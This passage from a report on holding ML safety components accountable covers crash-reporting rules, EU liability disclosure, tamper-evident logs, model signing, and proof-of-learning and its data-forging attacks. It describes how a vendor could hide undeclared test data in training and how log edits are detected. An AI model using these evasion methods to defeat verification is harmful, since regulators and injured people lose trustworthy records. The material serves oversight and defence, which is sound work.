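NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot as well as driverless cars. The version that applied to Cruise required a report within one day and an update on the tenth. A third amendment, in force since June 2025, relaxed this to five days for the most serious crashes and monthly reports for some of the others. A company with five days has less excuse for an incomplete report, but NHTSA learns of a dangerous fault later. The order requires a description of the crash but not the log, so NHTSA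 still has to request the data. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the description confidential. Tesla has often done so, and residents can then see that a crash happened but not how.

In California, the DMV oversees vehicle safety and the CPUC oversees passenger safety. CPUC (2024) announced in November 2024 that its staff would be able to adapt the reporting requirements as the industry develops. From July 2026, a separate state law lets police start a record themselves, by issuing a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, rather than relying on the company to do so.

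Many countries outside the United States apply UN vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 157, for systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways, requires a dedicated data recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision. The software version must also be identifiable for each entry, which EU machinery law does not expressly require for decision data.

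Such a recorder would have shown that the Cruise taxi detected a collision and then began to pull over. From that record, the DMV could have learned that the taxi had moved a second time. The recorder would not have shown the woman, because the regulation does not require camera images or a list of detected objects. National law determines who may read the data.

In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote. Under the draft, manufacturers must present a safety case, as the SMIRK team did for its pedestrian detector. They must also store data about automated driving, monitor their vehicles in service and report serious events to the authorities. An authority could then compare an accident with the manufacturer's earlier safety claims. After the Cruise accident, for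 example, it could have asked which test supported the claim that the taxi would respond safely to a person lying in front of it. But the manufacturer would still see the log first and write the report.

### When a court can order disclosure

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. But if a party loses electronic data, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the data were unfavourable to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that loses a log through carelessness can face only milder measures.

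The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does not depend on intent in this way. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective ML component can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Claimants must still show a defect, harm, and a link between the two, but the Directive makes these easier to show in several ways.

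| What the claimant shows | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | Orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds |
| The manufacturer has not disclosed that evidence | Presumes that the product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Presumes that it was defective |
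| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. They can also require a party to present its evidence in a form that others can understand, which matters if only the company's own software can open the log.

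If the Key Largo crash had happened under these rules, the plaintiffs could have asked for the snapshot as soon as they had a plausible case. Once they had shown that Tesla held the file and had not produced it, the court would have presumed a defect, even if Tesla's failure to produce it was an honest mistake. Tesla could still have argued that McGee's foot on the accelerator caused the crash. The plaintiffs would also have had to show that the file existed, which they needed a hacker to do in the Florida case.

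The Directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so for many years most accidents will involve cars and machines under the old rules. It also covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. If a company has lawfully deleted a log after the six months that the AI Act requires, it may have nothing left to disclose. An injured person should therefore write to the company within days of the accident, asking it to preserve the data and naming the vehicle or machine, the date and the time. The worker injured by the robot in the earlier example could do the same, although a court might first have to decide whether machinery law allows only the authorities to see the decision log.

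## How signed records can show that nothing was altered

A court can order a company to hand over a log, but the log proves little if somebody could have edited it after an accident. EU machinery law requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in their software, but that evidence is often stored on equipment the company controls. With cryptography, an outsider can check whether such a record was altered without trusting its owner, if somebody else received a short fingerprint of the record before anyone had a reason to change it.

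### From a fingerprint to a log that others hold

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method gives 32 bytes whether the file is one photograph or a whole trained model. Hashing the same file always gives the same result, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. To fingerprint a data set, engineers can hash every photograph, list the results and hash the list. They have to keep the original files, because saving a photograph again at lower quality changes its hash.

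A digital signature can show who produced a file, which a hash alone cannot. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. The secret key may belong to the engineer who approves a model, or the manufacturer may build it into a camera that signs its own log entries.

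If the camera signed each entry separately, somebody could delete an entry without leaving a trace. A hash chain prevents this by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so removing an entry breaks the next link. A log owner who also holds the signing key could still rebuild the chain. The owner must therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, who cannot read the log from the hash but can later use it to check whether the log has changed.

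### Four records, one of them altered

Suppose a model scores photographs of four pipes for corrosion, from 0 to 99, and an engineer must inspect any pipe that scores 50 or more. Pipe 2 scores 62, nobody inspects it, and it leaks. A manager changes the 62 to 26 so that the model appears to have missed the corrosion.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits. For record 2, 7 × 14 + 62 = 160, so the hash is 60.

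| Record | Score | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 62, changed to 26 | 60 | 24 |
| 3 | 35 | 55 | 03 |
| 4 | 8 | 93 | 29 |

The logging device signed each hash, and the regulator received the last one, 93, before the leak. How the forgery is detected depends on how much the manager changes.

| What the manager does | Which check fails |
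|---|---|
| Changes only the score | Record 2 now gives 24, but the log shows 60 |
| Also replaces the 60 with 24 | The signature on record 2, and the link to record 3, which now gives 03 instead of 55 |
| Also recalculates the hashes of records 3 and 4 | The signatures on records 2, 3 and 4 |
| Also signs everything again with a stolen key | The regulator's copy, which is 93 instead of 29 |

If someone deleted record 4, the remaining three records would still form a valid chain, and only the regulator's copy would show the deletion. That copy does not show which record changed or what it used to contain, so the plant also needs a backup.

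A change is easy to hide in the toy version. If the manager also changed the third score from 35 to 87, the third hash would return to 55 and the chain would again end in 93. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second change that hides the first.

Checking a chain means going through every record, but a hash tree, or Merkle tree, is quicker to check. The program hashes the records, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. To prove that record 2 belongs to a tree of four, the plant supplies that record, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. If a tree held all 946 million decisions the robot camera makes in a year, proving that one of them belonged to it would take only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

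If a plant sends its root at midnight and a pipe leaks at 2 p.m., somebody has ten hours to edit that day's records. The plant should therefore send the hashes of alarms and emergency stops immediately. Recipients should also compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest company could keep two versions of the log and send different roots to different recipients.

### Signing a model and the steps that produced it

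Several schemes apply these tools to ML. Each can help the investigator of a leak with a different question.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the model in use the one the vendor released? | A model signature |
| Which training run and which data produced it? | SLSA provenance |
| Did the right people carry out the steps in the right order? | in-toto records |
| Did anyone interfere with the computer during training? | Atlas records |
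| Which other models used the same faulty data? | Bills of materials |

OpenSSF Model Signing is software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in a model and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, and users can then verify that they are running exactly the model its developers created, according to Google (2025), which helped launch the software. It works with models of any format or size. OpenSSF considers signing especially important because the team that trains a large model is often not the team that uses it. A plant that buys its corrosion model is also using a model that another team trained.

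A valid signature doesn't help if it comes from a stranger, so the person checking must state whose signature to expect. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* take as inputs the signer's identity and the service that confirms it. The plant must also make sure the manifest covers the settings. If the robot camera's stopping distance is in a separate, unsigned file, a technician could cut it from 2 metres to 1.5 and the model's signature would still be valid.

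NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models, has also integrated the scheme, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). A plant could use the scheme to make up for missing version numbers by logging the model's hash with every output. The hash would distinguish two different models even if both were labelled "version 2".

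SLSA and in-toto began as ways to protect ordinary software. SLSA provenance is a signed description of how a system built a file and what it used to build it. With in-toto, the owner of a process specifies who may carry out each step and in what order, and whoever carries out a step signs a record of its inputs and outputs. Suppose a contractor labels the pipe photographs and a vendor trains the model. If the data entering training has a different hash from the data the contractor delivered, somebody changed the photographs or labels in between.

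In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the software developer ralphbean points out that model signatures, SLSA provenance and bills of materials can all use the same format, the in-toto statement, so a regulator would not need a separate tool to read each.

### Recording the training itself

All these records depend on the computer that makes them, and a vendor may rent that computer from someone else. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes running each step of building a model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields programs and data even from the machine's operator. The software hashes everything that enters and leaves a step, and signs the record with a key generated inside the protected area. Each record includes the hash of the previous step's record, and a hash tree stores them all. Someone checking the finished model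 can then trace it back to the original data.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training work. Reusing earlier results cut checking time by up to half. The tests adapted two existing language models, so they do not show how much work Atlas would add when training a large image model from scratch. Graphics processors, which developers use to train most image models, were also harder to cover.

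The design still requires trust in several parties. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware works as intended and that whoever runs the log is honest, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. All three researchers work for Intel, whose processors provide the protected area in the prototype. For convenience, the prototype put the checking software in the same component as the recording software, but a regulator would want to run its own checking software.

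Bills of materials are simpler records that list what went into a product. For an ML component, this includes data sets, earlier models and software. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX has fields for how developers collected and processed a data set and for its known biases. CycloneDX can hold performance figures for separate groups, so SMIRK's developers could have used it to list the miss rate for construction workers. But suppliers can leave many of these fields empty, and a bill of materials doesn't prove that its entries are accurate.

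Maruseac (2025), of Google's open-source security team, described plans to merge these lists with signatures and SLSA records, so that a user could find out which models had been trained on a poisoned data set. A vendor that discovered wrong labels in its photographs of insulated pipes could then warn every plant affected. In early 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues knew of no framework besides their own that used such formats to track the parts of ML models, so the practice was probably still rare.

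### The planned standard for operating logs

A model signature does not cover what the model does after installation. ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard on AI system logging, is meant to help record this. The draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote in late 2025 describes log entries with a time, source, event type, data and severity level. Providers must explain in the technical documentation how they decided which events to log, how accurate the times are, and what happens when the memory is full. An investigator could use that explanation to tell whether a missing entry was a design choice or a sign of tampering.

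The draft requires organisations to identify what protection their logs need against alteration, and says logging can include integrity checks. It also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know which events matter until the system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down. The clause-by-clause summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) advises companies to keep logs long-term only if regulations or other laws require it. This advice carries the same risk for a slow leak as the AI Act's six-month minimum.

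In June, Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO (2026) did not list it among the standards published in July, and it is unclear whether it has come out since. A European companion, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment on 28 May. The companion refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is the one intended to give providers a presumption that they meet the AI Act's logging rules. A separate international standard on data provenance was in its final vote until 24 September.

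### What a valid signature leaves open

If a worker labels a corroded pipe "no corrosion" and signs the file, the signature can show that nobody has changed the label since, but not that the label is correct. PG&E's drawings showed seamless pipe at San Bruno when the pipe was actually welded, and signing the drawings would not have corrected them.

A signature also does not show that the test photographs resemble the ones the drone will take. A matching hash proves that the test set has not changed since summer, even if none of its photographs include the snow the drone may encounter in winter.

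The hardest gap to close is an event that the software never logged, because a chain exposes only entries that were created and later deleted. Plants can look for unlogged events by comparing the log with a separate count. If the drone's flight record shows 1,240 photographs and the model's log has 1,238 entries, somebody has to explain the other two. This comparison would not detect a photograph that the camera failed to take.

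Signed records can show the order in which things happened. A developer that sends a regulator the hash of its pass marks before a test cannot relax them afterwards without being caught. Registering each test run before it starts makes the list of runs more trustworthy in the same way, because the developer must then explain any run without a result. A developer could still run the test secretly before registering it, unless an outsider holds the test photographs.

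### Proving which data trained a model

A signed list of training data shows what the developer declared, which may differ from what the developer used. Researchers have tried to address this by making the training itself checkable.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers save the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the data used between saves. A verifier picks one saved version, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the saved weights. The two rarely match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier accepts a small difference. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

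*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later work that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method. One danger is that someone could forge a second record that passes the check but lists different data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the model would then appear both to have been trained on certain examples and not to have been trained on them. The forger needs substitute data that change the weights in almost the same way as the original data, which becomes harder as the verifier allows smaller differences.

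*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) studies two other tricks, mostly using the language model GPT-2. A developer can join the records of two training runs to hide what happened early in the second, or can train on extra data without declaring it. The paper's defences include tests of what the model has memorised. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the researchers tested their defences against single attacks but not combinations.

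Undeclared training data are a particular danger for safety components. A vendor could secretly train the corrosion model on the 299 test photographs, pass the test without a miss, and submit a list of training data that looks complete but leaves those photographs out. Keeping the test data secret, as suggested earlier for machinery, would prevent this without requiring a proof of training.

A data owner may instead want to prove that a vendor did use certain data. A common approach is to check whether the model performs unusually well on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this is unsound, because nobody can work out how often a model not trained on the data would perform just as well. They recommend methods such as planting examples, called canaries, in the data beforehand. Suppose a plant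 randomly picks one of 1,000 harmless patterns and adds it to the photographs it supplies. A model not trained on those photographs would have only a one in 1,000 chance of performing better on that pattern than on the other 999. If the vendor's model does so, that is good evidence that the vendor used the photographs, but it does not reveal what else the vendor used.

### Letting outsiders check without seeing everything

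A plant could send its log's root to the regulator and a residents' committee every night. A year of daily roots takes up less than 12 kilobytes and reveals nothing about the model. After a leak, the committee could ask for the pipe's log entry and check it against the root with free software. If the plant refused, the committee could still show the regulator that a log existed for that date, which the Key Largo plaintiffs needed a hacker to establish.

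An entry may contain an engineer's name or a confidential image. If the software hashes each part of the entry separately, the plant can reveal the pipe number, score and model hash and withhold the rest. The software must attach a long random number to each part before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could work out a withheld score by hashing all 100 possible scores and seeing which one matched.

The committee, not the plant, should choose which entries to open, and only after it has the root. As in the earlier calculation for test photographs, if one entry in 100 were false, a random sample of 299 would very probably include at least one false entry. Someone would still have to recognise it as false, for example an independent engineer who could examine the pipes.

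Residents also want to know whether the model works, which they can't learn from a log. An independent laboratory could test the model on secret photographs and publish a signed statement with the miss rate, the conditions tested, and the hashes of the model and the test set. If the model's hash matches the one in the plant's log, residents can tell that the logged model is the one the laboratory tested, without anyone having to publish the weights or the photographs. Residents would still depend on the laboratory's competence and on the plant's device logging the hash of the model it runs.

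Technology can replace some of this trust. Spoczynski and colleagues describe Laminator, a system that uses protected hardware to produce verifiable statements about a model's properties. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a hidden model gave a certain result on hidden data, but for a large network, computing the proof takes far more work than running the network. For most plants, a laboratory that both sides accept would be cheaper and easier to explain at a public meeting.

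The regulator needs more than the committee does, including the full log, the test data and enough access to repeat the tests. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lets third parties see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. A regulator can meet those conditions, but a group of volunteers may not. The plant could still give the volunteers the roots, because a root reveals none of the log's contents.
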